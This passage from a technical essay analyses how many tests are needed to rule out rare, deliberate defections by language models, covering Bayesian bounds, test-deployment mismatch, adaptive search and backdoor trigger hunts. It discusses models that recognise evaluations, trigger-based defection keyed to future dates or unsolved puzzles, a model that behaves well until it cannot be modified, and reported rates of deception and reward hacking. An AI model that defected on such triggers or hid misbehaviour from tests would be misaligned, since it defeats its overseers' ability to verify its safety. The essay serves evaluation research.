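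θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − g)/(1 − p))^m.

Say the tester wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most one in a million, and the prior evidence concerns a rate of one in ten million.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one in ten million | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | none |

The rule of three requires 3 million tests with no prior evidence, so a 50% prior doesn't reduce the number of tests. The number can go up because the two methods are used to answer slightly different questions. Fewer tests are needed at the other end of the table, where the tester was already nearly sure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the mileage required to test cars could become feasible with relatively high prior confidence.

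The tester may also have some confidence that the model never defects. Suppose they are 90% sure of this, and assume nothing about how often it defects if they are wrong. After m clean tests, the chance of another m uses without a defection is at least 97.4%, provided that the uses resemble the tests. Treating all defection rates as equally likely would give 50%. But over a hundred times as many uses as tests, the guaranteed chance is only about 90.5%, barely more than the 90% guaranteed without any testing.

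A clean record is good evidence for a similar amount of further use, but not for much more. This suggests expanding use in stages, with each clean stage justifying a somewhat larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one such method, confidence bootstrapping, which uses conservative bounds to decide how far to extend the use of driverless cars. It also describes ways to carry evidence over from one software version to the next, if the assessor can argue that the change was an improvement.

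The calculations so far treat the tests as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes this assumption by adding a second unknown, the chance that a test fails if the previous one failed. The assessor then has to say how confident they are that failures cluster.

### When the failures may be deliberate

These methods come from fields in which failures are usually accidents, but the arithmetic is the same for deliberate failures. Conservative Bayesian inference has an advantage with deliberate failures because it already assumes that an unacceptable failure rate would be one of the hardest to detect, as a model or saboteur trying to avoid detection would want.

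The prior confidence is much harder to carry over to a large language model. Johnson and Butler's approach requires a system simple enough to analyse, and a large language model has billions of weights that no engineer chose individually. The record of similar systems may not help either. If several generations of models had all learned to behave differently from 2032 onwards, as in Hilton's example, each would have a perfect record until then, and those records would give testers unwarranted confidence in later models. Running two models and comparing their answers would also give little protection if both respond to the same trigger. Separately written aircraft programs might fail together because their programmers made the same mistake, but two models with the same trigger would fail together every time it appeared.

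Evidence about training may be more useful. A developer can check who had access to the training data, or whether training rewarded the model for behaving well only when someone was watching. It seems reasonable to trust a model more after such checks, but it is hard to say how much more. Engineers can compare their past confidence in a type of software with how often it later failed. The same comparison for deliberate defections would need many models whose rare behaviour was already known, and clean test records can't establish that behaviour.

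A driverless car that rarely injures anyone seriously is probably less likely to kill someone, because many of the same mistakes lead to both. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers, which is possible because police and engineers know what those crashes looked like. But a model that defects deliberately may make no smaller mistakes of the same kind for a tester to learn from, and the tester may have no example of the situation that triggers the defection.

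A more specific weakness of staged release is that it relies on each use carrying about the same risk as the last, so that a clean stage is evidence about the next one. The grid agent described by Hubinger and colleagues behaves well until its developers can no longer modify it. If a model had learned a similar strategy, each clean stage would give the developer a reason to extend its use and would bring it closer to the point where it would defect.

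## Does testing on inputs like those of real use close the gap?

A clean record limits the test rate ε, but the harm a model does depends on the deployment rate δ. Testers can bring the two rates closer by using inputs like those the model will receive in deployment. This helps a great deal with common faults but much less with rare ones, because users will run the model far more often than testers did and no set of test inputs matches future use exactly.

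### What a mismatch costs

Besides the car in snow, Srivastava gives the example of a language model whose benchmark contains hardly any toxic prompts. Some of the model's users write in toxic language most of the time, so for them δ is large even though ε is close to zero.

He measures the effect on a model's deployment risk, which is its average loss per use on a scale from 0 to 1. Let L be the difference between the average loss on inputs in S and on other inputs. The honest twin never incurs this extra loss, so the risks of M and the twin differ by δL. Srivastava proves that, however a tester estimates deployment risk from m random tests, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

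(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof uses the total variation argument for random tests, which shows that any decision rule confuses M with its twin with probability at least ½(1 − ε)^m. An estimate closer to the wrong model's risk is off by at least half the gap between the two models' risks, or δL/2. Multiplying the probability by the error gives the bound.

The first part, δL, is how much worse M is in use than its twin. The second part, the miss probability, is the only one that testing can reduce. Suppose a buyer drives only in snow, so that δ is 1, and the car crashes on an extra one in ten snowy trips, so that L is 0.1. If snow makes up one in a million test scenes, then after 10,000 tests the estimated crash rate is still off by at least 2.5 percentage points. After three million tests, that minimum falls to about 0.12 points.

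The bound is lower than the error a tester can actually achieve. With no test results, the tester's best guess is that the car's crash rate is 5 points above its twin's, which is wrong by 5 points whichever car it is. Srivastava leaves open how close a real method could come to his bound. With only these two models to consider, the smallest achievable error is between two and four times the bound.

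If the tests match real use, ε equals δ, which helps a lot. By the rule of three, m clean tests then put δ below about 3/m, so M's average risk is within 3L/m of the twin's. For the car, 10,000 clean tests would limit the extra crashes to about 3 in 100,000 trips. But this is an average per trip, so the total number of extra crashes could still be large if there are many trips.

### If the tests matched real use exactly

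Suppose that ε equals δ, and that users run the model n times after m tests. The chance that all the tests are clean and at least one use produces a defection is

(1 − ε)^m × (1 − (1 − ε)^n).

The product is largest at an intermediate ε, because a high ε makes the first factor small (the tests would probably have caught the defection) and a low ε makes the second factor small (the defection would probably never happen). If q is (1 − ε)^m, the product is q(1 − q^(n/m)). When n equals m, this is q(1 − q), and the chance reaches its maximum of 25% when q is one half. In general, the maximum comes where q^(n/m) equals 1/(1 + n/m).

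| Later uses per test | Highest chance of clean tests followed by a defection | Defections expected in the tests, at that rate | Defections expected in use, at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 71.5% | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 94.5% | 0.046 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.2% | 0.007 | 6.9 |

These are worst cases over ε, not the probability that any particular model will defect. But when uses greatly outnumber tests, many values of ε are nearly as bad as the worst. With a million tests and a billion uses, the chance is above 90% for any rate between about 2 in a billion and 1 in 10 million. Testing and repair may push models towards such rates, because developers find and fix the more frequent defections but miss the rarer ones.

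The Alignment Research Center makes the same argument about training. Even if a model can't tell training inputs from real ones, it usually spends more time in use than in training. It could therefore act catastrophically with a constant probability low enough that it doesn't do so during training, but high enough that it probably will eventually. The Center points to a similar argument in section 4.5 of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that introduced deceptive alignment.

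Typical evaluations are small compared with real use. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on evaluations resembling the suite OpenAI uses before a release. The tests for scheming, or covert misbehaviour, had about 10,000 samples, those for reward hacking, or cheating on tasks, had about 1,000, and one internal question set had 360. They also sampled about 700,000 conversations from part of GPT-5.4's traffic over two weeks.

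Even if 10,000 tests had matched those 700,000 conversations perfectly, the worst-case chance that the model would pass every test and then defect in use would be about 93%. This worst case occurs when the model defects in roughly one conversation in 164,000. For a model that handled 100 million conversations, the worst-case chance would be 99.9%, and running a million tests would lower it only to 94.5%. Keeping the worst-case chance below 5% takes about seven tests for every later conversation, which is hardly practical for a widely used model.

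### Evaluations built from real conversations

Ordinary safety tests are far from a perfect match for real use, partly because models can recognise them. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 finished transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It classified 99.99% of the scheming tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that made the same judgements, and misbehaved only when it thought an input came from real use, would have had an opportunity to do so in about one in 10,000 of those tests and about 95% of real conversations. Nobody has reported that GPT-5.2 behaves this way, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. But the example shows how ε can be almost zero when δ is not.

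One remedy is to measure behaviour on real traffic. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes running automated monitors on large samples of traffic from trials of GPT-5.2 before its full release. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and looked for replies that misrepresented that reasoning or the model's actions. They found deception in 1.6% of the traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. On prompts like those that had previously led to deception, the rates were 5.4% for GPT-5.2 and 11.8% for GPT-5.1.

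On one artificial test, the measured rate of deception rose instead. When the testers removed the images from questions about charts and demanded answers in a strict format, GPT-5.2 answered anyway in 88.8% of cases, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes part of the result to the model giving priority to the format instruction. Someone who ran only this test would have concluded that deception had become much more common. The choice of test inputs can therefore affect whether a new model looks better or worse than the old one, as well as by how much.

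In a trial with real users, a serious defection does real harm. The replay method of Williams and colleagues avoids this. They cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply, which no user sees. An automated judge then checks the reply for misbehaviour. They used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed the final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates.

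The forecasts for several GPT-5 models were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. On the study's main statistical measure, however, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

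Williams and colleagues made their largest error on calculator hacking, where they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For the behaviours they tracked, recent conversations seem to represent future ones well.

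But the behaviours tracked were fairly common, each occurring in at least 2 of every 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies. OpenAI says the method, as used in these experiments, can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would still appear about 500 times in 100 million replies.

Agents that write code or use other tools are harder to replay, because their inputs include the results of their own actions. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools, and tested the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. With the basic simulator, the judge wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator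 also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This is encouraging, but a more capable model might detect differences that this judge missed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the judge relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop in flags could be because it missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. For any kind of misbehaviour that never appeared, 54,000 clean tasks give a 95% upper bound on its rate of about one in 18,000. A few days after publication, OpenAI added a warning to the card that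 the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### What realistic tests still leave out

Even a large collection of real conversations leaves some out. For privacy and technical reasons, Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If GPT-5.4 had misbehaved only in conversations with attached files, replaying the others would not have shown it. The replayed openings also contain an older model's replies, so the tests miss any situation that only the new model's own earlier replies would create. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but that may not hold for much rarer behaviour.

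Use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the models' standing instructions during deployment may explain some of the weekly variation. World events, new tools and seasonal habits can change what users ask. A more capable model may also attract new kinds of work that don't appear in the old conversations.

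When defections are rare, even a small mismatch between the test inputs and the real ones matters. Because S is a set of inputs, δ can exceed ε by as much as the total variation distance between the two. Srivastava calculates that an imperfect stand-in for real use can add an error of up to L times that distance to an estimate of deployment risk. If the tests never include a kind of input that makes up 1% of future use, δ could still be 1% after a billion clean tests. To show that δ is below one in a million, a tester would have to match real use to within about one in a million and check the match without access to future inputs.

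Testers can't include some inputs in a test, even ones they can describe. Examples are Hilton's document from 2032 and the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody has found yet, though anyone who had them could check them by multiplying. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a model might choose a puzzle that it expects someone to solve, or predict some feature of the future that its testers don't foresee.

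If the tester's distribution gives S a probability of zero, the probability of missing S is 1, however many tests they run. Srivastava's bound then stays at δL/4, and finding no defections doesn't change the odds that the model defects.

The tester could widen the distribution by adding random noise to training inputs, which the Center notes makes them more likely to include a catastrophic one. In the limit, where all inputs are equally likely, every catastrophic input has some chance of coming up, but that chance may be too small to help. For example, a random number of the right length has a less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ chance of being a factor of RSA-2048. The Center adds that the catastrophic inputs in such a distribution may be mostly unrealistic and may include few of those the model will meet. Other AI systems could write more realistic inputs, but they can't supply a solution, such as those factors,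 that they can't find either.

### Is a defection that is rare in use harmless?

When harms are small and matter only as they add up, a defection too rare to show up in realistic tests is also too rare to matter. According to Williams and colleagues, about 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies presented something as true although the model's own chain of thought indicated otherwise. At that rate, 100 million replies would include about 322,000 such cases, and ten more caused by a hidden trigger would make almost no difference. A developer can also correct or withdraw the model after the first few small harms.

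The argument fails when a single defection is catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center reserves that word for behaviour that must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth, and calls a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian undesirable but not catastrophic. At a rate of one in 10 million, 100 million uses would produce ten defections on average, and there would be no chance to learn from the first. This risk can look negligible in an average loss. If a catastrophe counts as 1 on Srivastava's scale from 0 to 1, everyday mistakes must lie very close to 0, and a δL of one in 10 million seems tiny.

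A low average rate can also hide a high rate for some users. If one driver in 100,000 lives where it always snows, defections in snow are rare across the fleet, but that driver faces them on every trip.

A rare defection may also become more common. The Center points out that users may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the developer spent on testing, and that people often find ways around a model's safeguards soon after its release. Once someone publishes an input that works, δ depends on how many people want to use it rather than how often they would come across it by accident.

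## Can a tester who chooses each query after the last answer do better?

The counts so far apply to a passive tester. An adaptive tester, such as a red team, can also try inputs that no ordinary user would send, which helps a great deal if they have some idea of where S lies. But reacting to earlier answers doesn't help find an all-or-nothing trigger.

### One defection input among N

Suppose a model accepts N possible inputs and defects on exactly one of them, which is equally likely to be any of the N. The honest twin's answers don't depend on which input that is.

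An adaptive tester follows a rule that chooses each query from the answers so far. A query that misses the defection input gets the same answer the twin would give, so until the first hit, the rule chooses the same queries it would choose for the twin, wherever the defection input is. A tester who had the twin could therefore run the rule on it beforehand, write down the m queries, and send them to the model without looking at any answers. This list would find the defection input exactly when the adaptive tester would.

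A list of m distinct queries, out of N possible inputs, contains the defection input with probability m/N. With a million possible inputs and 10,000 queries, the chance is 1% under any rule for choosing the queries. If the rule involves random choices, or the model samples its outputs, the argument holds for each possible outcome of the randomness, and therefore for the average.

The only gain over random testing comes from not repeating queries. A tester who draws uniformly at random from the N inputs needs about 3N tests for a 95% chance of a hit, while one who never repeats a query needs 0.95N. The average number of tests needed falls from N to about N/2. But when the number of tests m is much smaller than N, repeats are rare. In the example, 10,000 random draws would have a 0.995% chance of finding the defection input, compared with 1% for 10,000 different queries. A quantum computer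 running Grover's search would need only about √N queries, but it would have to run the model on a superposition of inputs, which no ordinary interface allows.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives a similar result without using probabilities. A learner has to identify one secret string among the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and may ask whether any particular string is the secret (a membership query). In the proof, an adversary who hasn't yet chosen a secret answers "no" each time and crosses that string off a list. As long as two strings remain, both are consistent with all the answers, so the learner can't know which is right. Each query removes at most one string, so in the worst case the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries. The learner can skip the last string, knowing that a secret exists, but a tester who also has to consider the honest twin would have to try all 2ⁿ.

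Knowing that the system is simple doesn't shorten this search. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Angluin notes that it needs only n + 2 states to recognise a single string of length n. Recognising one 100-bit string therefore takes only 102 states, but trying every 100-bit string at a billion queries per second would take about 40 trillion years.

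Approximate identification from random samples takes far fewer tests than exact identification, and the number of samples grows only in proportion to n. If none of the samples is the secret, the learner may name any string that hasn't come up. This answer is probably wrong, but it counts as a success because the named string and the real secret are both too rare to matter under the sampling distribution. A safety tester can't accept that standard if a single defection would be catastrophic.

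### A hidden region of many inputs

Srivastava uses a hash construction to extend the limit to a region S of density ε. The hash function h assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and S consists of the inputs whose number is below ε. He draws h at random from a family of functions whose values at any m different inputs behave like m independent random numbers. Polynomials with m coefficients form one such family.

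An adaptive tester's queries again follow a list that doesn't depend on h until one of them hits S. Each query on the list lies in S with probability ε, so the chance that at least one does is no more than the sum of these probabilities:

Pr[at least one hit] ≤ mε.

With 100,000 queries and an ε of one in a million, the chance is at most 10%.

Srivastava gives only this bound, but an exact figure follows from his construction. Because the hash values are independent, m different queries all miss with probability (1 − ε)^m, the same as for a passive tester. The earlier table of random tests therefore applies to adaptive testers too. If S has a density of one in a million, they still need about 3 million queries for a 95% chance of finding an input in it.

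When defections differ from the twin's outputs by a total variation distance of only c, cε replaces ε, as it does for passive tests. Srivastava's formula for this case seems to contain a mistake. It multiplies the adaptive bound by 1 − c, which gives zero when c is 1, but he says the formula should match his main result there.

These calculations average over a random S, but a real model has one particular S. Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977, states that no randomised method can do better on its worst problem than the best deterministic method does on average over problems drawn from any chosen probability distribution. A randomised method amounts to picking a deterministic method at random, so if no deterministic method succeeds with an average probability above mε, no randomised method does either. A method's success probability on its worst problem can't exceed its average,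 so for every adaptive tester there is some S that the tester finds with probability at most mε.

The hard S can differ for each tester. A tester who happens to guess a particular S will find it on the first query, so the result limits only methods meant to work for every possible S.

### Does a large gap between test and deployment rates need cryptography?

Srivastava also states the adaptive limit as an error in estimating deployment risk. For any adaptive tester, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

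(εL/4)(1 − mε),

where L is the extra loss from a defection. For 100,000 queries, an ε of one in a million and an L of 0.1, this is about 2 in 100 million. His passive bound, (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, gives 2.3 percentage points for the same values if δ is 1. The adaptive bound looks almost harmless by comparison because it contains ε where the passive bound contains δ.

The difference comes from the hash construction. Each input lies in S with probability ε, so for any distribution of inputs chosen before S is drawn, including the deployment distribution, the average share that falls in S is ε. δ therefore equals ε on average, and a δ of 100 times ε would occur for at most one draw of S in a hundred. Srivastava concludes that a δ much larger than ε is "a computational phenomenon" and produces one with a trapdoor function, a cryptographic function that only the holder of a secret can reverse.

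His conclusion is right if the deployment distribution is fixed before S is drawn. But if the distribution can depend on S, a query-counting argument is enough to prove the gap. Suppose S is drawn first and the model's users then send only inputs from S. Now δ is 1, but a tester who doesn't know S still finds an input in it with probability at most mε. M's risk exceeds its twin's by L for every possible S, so the argument for passive tests also applies to adaptive testers and gives the same bound, (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. In the example, the minimum error goes back up to 2.3 percentage points, without any cryptographic assumption.

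Whether δ is close to ε depends on whether something in the world steers real inputs towards S. A person who planted a trigger, such as a password, could do this by using it, and needs to know only the trigger. A user who discovers the trigger could publish it. In Hilton's example, ordinary documents will enter S when 2032 arrives, even if nobody knows about S. If S were a random scatter of inputs that nobody knew, we would have no reason to expect ordinary use to favour it, and it would be reasonable to assume that δ is close to ε. Cryptography supports a stronger claim, that finding S can remain infeasible even for a tester who has enough information to identify it in principle.

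### The search as a game

The search can be treated as a game between the tester and an opponent. The tester chooses a method for picking queries, which may involve random choices, to maximise the chance of a hit. The opponent chooses S from a set of possible regions to minimise that chance. The opponent may know the tester's method but not the outcomes of its random choices.

Suppose there are K = 20 possible regions that don't overlap, and one query inside a region is enough to check it. If the tester always checks the regions in the same order, an opponent who knows the order will choose the last region as S. If the tester checks them in a random order, m queries find S with probability m/20 whatever the opponent does. The opponent can prevent the tester from doing better than this by choosing S uniformly at random.

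| Queries | Fixed order known to the opponent | Random order without repeats | Random region each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 25% | 23% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| 19 | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 64% |

Developers who publish a fixed set of test prompts are in a similar position to the tester in the second column. Choosing prompts at random takes no extra tests and protects the tester against an opponent who knows the method.

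The tester does better if a single query can check several regions at once. Suppose the tester knows that the trigger is one of 1,000 phrases and that the model defects whenever the phrase appears, whatever else is in the input. If one input can hold 50 phrases, 20 queries cover all 1,000, while random prompts might include the right phrase only once in a million tries. This saving comes from knowing what kind of trigger to look for, since the tester can write all 20 queries in advance. Adapting helps only after a query triggers a defection. The tester can then find the responsible phrase by repeatedly splitting that query's 50 phrases in half, which takes at most six more queries.

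In general, let p be the highest probability, given what the tester knows, that any single input lies in S. Adding up the probabilities as before shows that m queries hit S with probability at most mp. In Srivastava's construction, every input has probability ε of lying in S, so p is ε. In the phrase example, p is 5%. Much of a red team's skill lies in raising p by guessing well what might make a model defect.

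It is reasonable to assume a deliberate opponent when someone may have planted a trigger with the developer's tests in mind, but that assumption is too pessimistic for many accidental faults. If a car drives badly in snow, nobody chose that fault to defeat the testers, and an engineer might think of testing in snow on the first day.

### What property testing adds

The game treats possible defection regions as little more than a list, but property testing has studied functions with more structure. One well-studied example is the k-junta, a function of n variables that depends on at most k of them. *Lower Bounds for Tolerant Junta and Unateness Testing* (Levi and Waingarten, 2018) reviews how many queries it takes to tell a k-junta from a function that is further than a tolerance τ from every k-junta. An adaptive tester can do this with about k log k + k/τ queries, ignoring constant factors.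 A non-adaptive tester, who must fix every query in advance, needs about k^(3/2)/τ, up to logarithmic factors.

Adapting helps here, by roughly a factor of ten for k = 100 and a small τ, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The tester can use the answers in this problem to decide where to look next, which isn't possible before the first hit on an all-or-nothing trigger. But both counts still grow in proportion to 1/τ, and by the counting argument no tester can avoid this. A function that always outputs 0 is a k-junta. If someone changes its output to 1 on a random set containing a share 2τ of the inputs, the new function is almost certainly further than τ from every k-junta when n is large. No tester can notice the change without hitting the set, which takes on the order of 1/τ queries. In the same way, knowing a great deal about how an honest model behaves doesn't reduce the number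 of queries needed to find a small, arbitrary exception.

Levi and Waingarten also show that testing takes more queries if the tester must accept functions that are close to having the property, not just those that have it exactly. When both tolerances are constants, a non-adaptive tester for k-juntas then needs at least about k² queries, compared with about k^(3/2) otherwise. A safety tester must similarly accept some imperfect models if honest models sometimes make the mistake in question.

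The number of queries can also rise when the tester knows the distribution that defines distance only through samples, as in the earlier example of monotone functions. This setting is called distribution-free testing. In *Tight Bounds for the Distribution-Free Testing of Monotone Conjunctions*, Chen and Xie (2015) study functions that output 1 exactly when every feature on some list is present. They prove that, for a constant tolerance, distinguishing these functions from functions that are far from all of them takes about n^(1/3) queries, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of features. This holds for adaptive testers too.

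The n^(1/3) comes from faults that no single answer can reveal. Suppose input a lacks one group of features, input b lacks another, and input c lacks both. If a true conjunction outputs 1 on a, its list can't include any feature missing from a, and the same goes for b. So if it outputs 1 on both, it must also output 1 on c. Chen and Xie construct a function that breaks this rule on about n^(2/3) such triples, and they draw the samples only from these triples. A tester who sees at most one input from each triple can't detect the fault from the samples. By the birthday paradox, two samples are unlikely to come from the same triple until the tester has drawn about the square root of n^(2/3), which is n^(1/3). The hardest part of the proof is choosing the function's other outputs so that extra queries don't reveal the fault.

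A defection is easier to recognise, because with a perfect judge a single output in S is enough. The result is more relevant to testers who check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. It also describes only how the number of queries grows with n, because the proven minimum is n^(1/3) divided by the cube of log n, times an unknown constant. With a million features, that expression is less than one before the constant is applied, so it gives no useful minimum.

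### Audits of models that can fit anything

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about adaptive queries in a different setting. A regulator checks whether a web platform's model treats two groups equally, measured by demographic parity, the difference between the shares of each group that receive a favourable decision. The platform tells the regulator what class of models it uses, and the regulator then sends queries, adaptively if it wishes. After the audit, the platform may switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers on the audited inputs.

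The auditor therefore wants to know how widely demographic parity could vary among all the models consistent with the answers. If the class contains every possible function, the width of this range is

2 − (share of the first group audited + share of the second group audited).

An audit of 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2, so the platform could still treat the groups very differently afterwards. Only the number of people audited in each group affects this range, so random sampling with the right proportions is as good as any adaptive strategy (Godinot and colleagues' "No need to aim" theorem).

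They also analyse a less flexible class, in which a model stores the answers to a limited number of inputs and outputs 0 for the rest. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 queries, the best possible set of queries beat random sampling when the model could store up to about 700 answers, but not when it could store more. In experiments on three datasets, classes that could fit arbitrary labels more closely generally left more room for manipulation after a random audit.

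Godinot and colleagues conclude that no one can audit the large models now in use more efficiently than by random sampling, but their proof doesn't establish this. For models that can fit any modest set of answers while staying accurate elsewhere, they prove only a minimum width for the range. That minimum applies to every audit, so it doesn't rule out a method more efficient than random sampling.

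Their setting also differs from the search for a rare defection. M stays the same during and after the tests, whereas their platform can replace its model. Demographic parity is an average over many people, so random sampling would measure it easily if the platform couldn't replace its model. Both problems share the assumption that the answer to one input reveals nothing about the answers to others. Real models don't fully satisfy this assumption, because training usually makes them respond similarly to similar inputs. An adaptive tester can use this regularity if it extends to the inputs around S.

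## What must a model reveal for search to beat random testing?

A tester who chooses queries one at a time can beat random testing in two ways. If the model's answers outside S depend on where S is, the tester can learn from queries that miss. The tester may also know beforehand what inputs in S are likely to look like. Either advantage can shorten a search from centuries to minutes. Without them, the tester improves on random testing only by not repeating queries.

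### Three versions of a 40-bit trigger

Suppose a model defects only when its input contains one particular 40-bit string. There are 2⁴⁰ such strings, or about 1.1 trillion. If a partly correct string has no visible effect on the model's output, the tester has to try strings until one works, which takes about 550 billion queries on average. At a thousand queries per second, that takes about 17 years.

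Now suppose the string is split into four blocks of ten bits, and the model's answer changes slightly when the first block is right, again when the first two are right, and so on. The change could be as small as an unusual choice of word. The tester tries the 1,024 possible first blocks until the answer changes, keeps the one that worked, and moves on to the second block. This takes at most 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 queries, or about four seconds. If the answer changes with every correct bit, the tester can set the bits one at a time in only about 40 queries.

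The trigger is equally rare in all three versions, so random testing takes equally long on each. Search is faster in the last two because the tester can keep each partial success, so the work for the separate parts adds up instead of multiplying.

A search that relies on yes-or-no answers needs at least 40 queries to guarantee identifying the string, because each answer at best halves the number of strings still possible.

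A partial match may be harder to notice when the model samples its outputs at random. Suppose each correct bit only raises the share of answers containing some phrase from 10% to 20%. To keep the chance of misjudging a bit to 0.1%, the tester needs about 470 runs per bit, or about 19,000 for the whole string, which is still far fewer than 550 billion.

### Two families that look equally easy to search

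Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, prove that knowing how often triggers work and how often each answer comes up isn't enough to predict how hard a search will be. They study image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the classifier give a particular "target" label to images that contain a trigger. The tester has a list of candidate triggers and knows that the classifier is one of H possible ones, but not which. Each query adds a candidate trigger to an image and returns the classifier's label. The tester has to name a trigger that works.

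Hwang and Seok construct two families of classifiers, FAST and SLOW. Each classifier has exactly one working trigger, and the attack success rates (how often each candidate trigger produces the target label) are identical in the two families. For a randomly chosen classifier, each query also returns each label with the same probability in both families. The families differ only in which classifiers return which non-target labels.

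When H is 24, the hardest part of the search is telling 16 of the classifiers apart. In FAST, the tester can halve the remaining classifiers with each query, going from 16 to 1 in four queries. In SLOW, the first query also cuts 16 to 8, but the second divides the classifiers in nearly the same way as the first, so in the worst case it rules out only two more. After that, each query may rule out only one, and the search takes seven queries in all.

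Except in the very smallest families, FAST needs log₂(2H/3) queries and SLOW needs H/3 − 1, so the gap widens as H grows. If the tester records only whether the classifier gave the target label, both families need H − 1 queries, because each query then checks only one classifier.

| Possible classifiers (H) | FAST | SLOW | Either family, yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
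| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

These numbers guarantee success. The pattern holds even if the tester accepts some chance of failure. At H = 24, a tester who accepts a 50% chance of failure still needs 11 yes-or-no queries.

To check that real neural networks can behave this way, Hwang and Seok trained a FAST and a SLOW version of every classifier in the first three rows, for a total of 168 networks. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. The triggers were small patterns in the corner of the image. All 6,048 answers they checked matched the designed tables. Each network's intended trigger worked on at least 99.97% of 9,000 test images, and no other candidate reached 90%. The exact query counts therefore apply to the trained networks too.

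But they trained the networks to give these answers, including the labels that helped the tester. The tester also knew how every possible classifier would answer every query. Someone testing a language model has no comparable information, and an ordinary backdoor may not produce such helpful labels.

A second experiment by Hwang and Seok used more ordinary backdoors and a practical search method. After 32,768 queries against a standard backdoor, the method found a working trigger in 89.2% of runs when it used all the labels and in 86.7% when it used only yes-or-no answers. Against a backdoor designed to resist this kind of search, it succeeded in 7.5% of runs with all the labels and 8.3% with yes-or-no answers. Against another backdoor, it never succeeded. The extra labels made no consistent difference, but this might reflect a weakness of the search method rather than a lack of information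 in the labels. The method's developers had also tuned it on the same classifiers.

Even with yes-or-no answers, this search got more information than a search for an all-or-nothing trigger would. It tried each candidate trigger on 64 images and counted how many received the target label. A partly correct trigger may work on some images, in which case a rising count would show that the search was getting closer.

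### Turning one rare event into nine common ones

Multilevel splitting uses a rising score of this kind to find inputs in S and estimate their probability. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), Kahn and Harris introduced such methods in the 1950s to study particle transmission, and Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth did so to study the shapes of polymer molecules.

The method needs a score s(x) that reaches some threshold exactly when x is in S. The tester sets a series of rising levels, L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K, which is the threshold. To reach the threshold an input must pass every level, so

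ε = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_(K−1)].

If each factor is one in ten, nine of them make one in a billion. The adaptive version, which Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, chooses the levels as it goes. With a population of 1,000 inputs, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the tester's distribution and score the model's answers.
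2. Set the first level at the score that the best 100 inputs reach, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again.
4. Make small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes its score below the current level. A further acceptance rule keeps the inputs in the proportions that the original distribution would give them above that level.
5. Set the next level in the same way, and repeat until the level reaches the threshold. Multiply the surviving shares to estimate ε.

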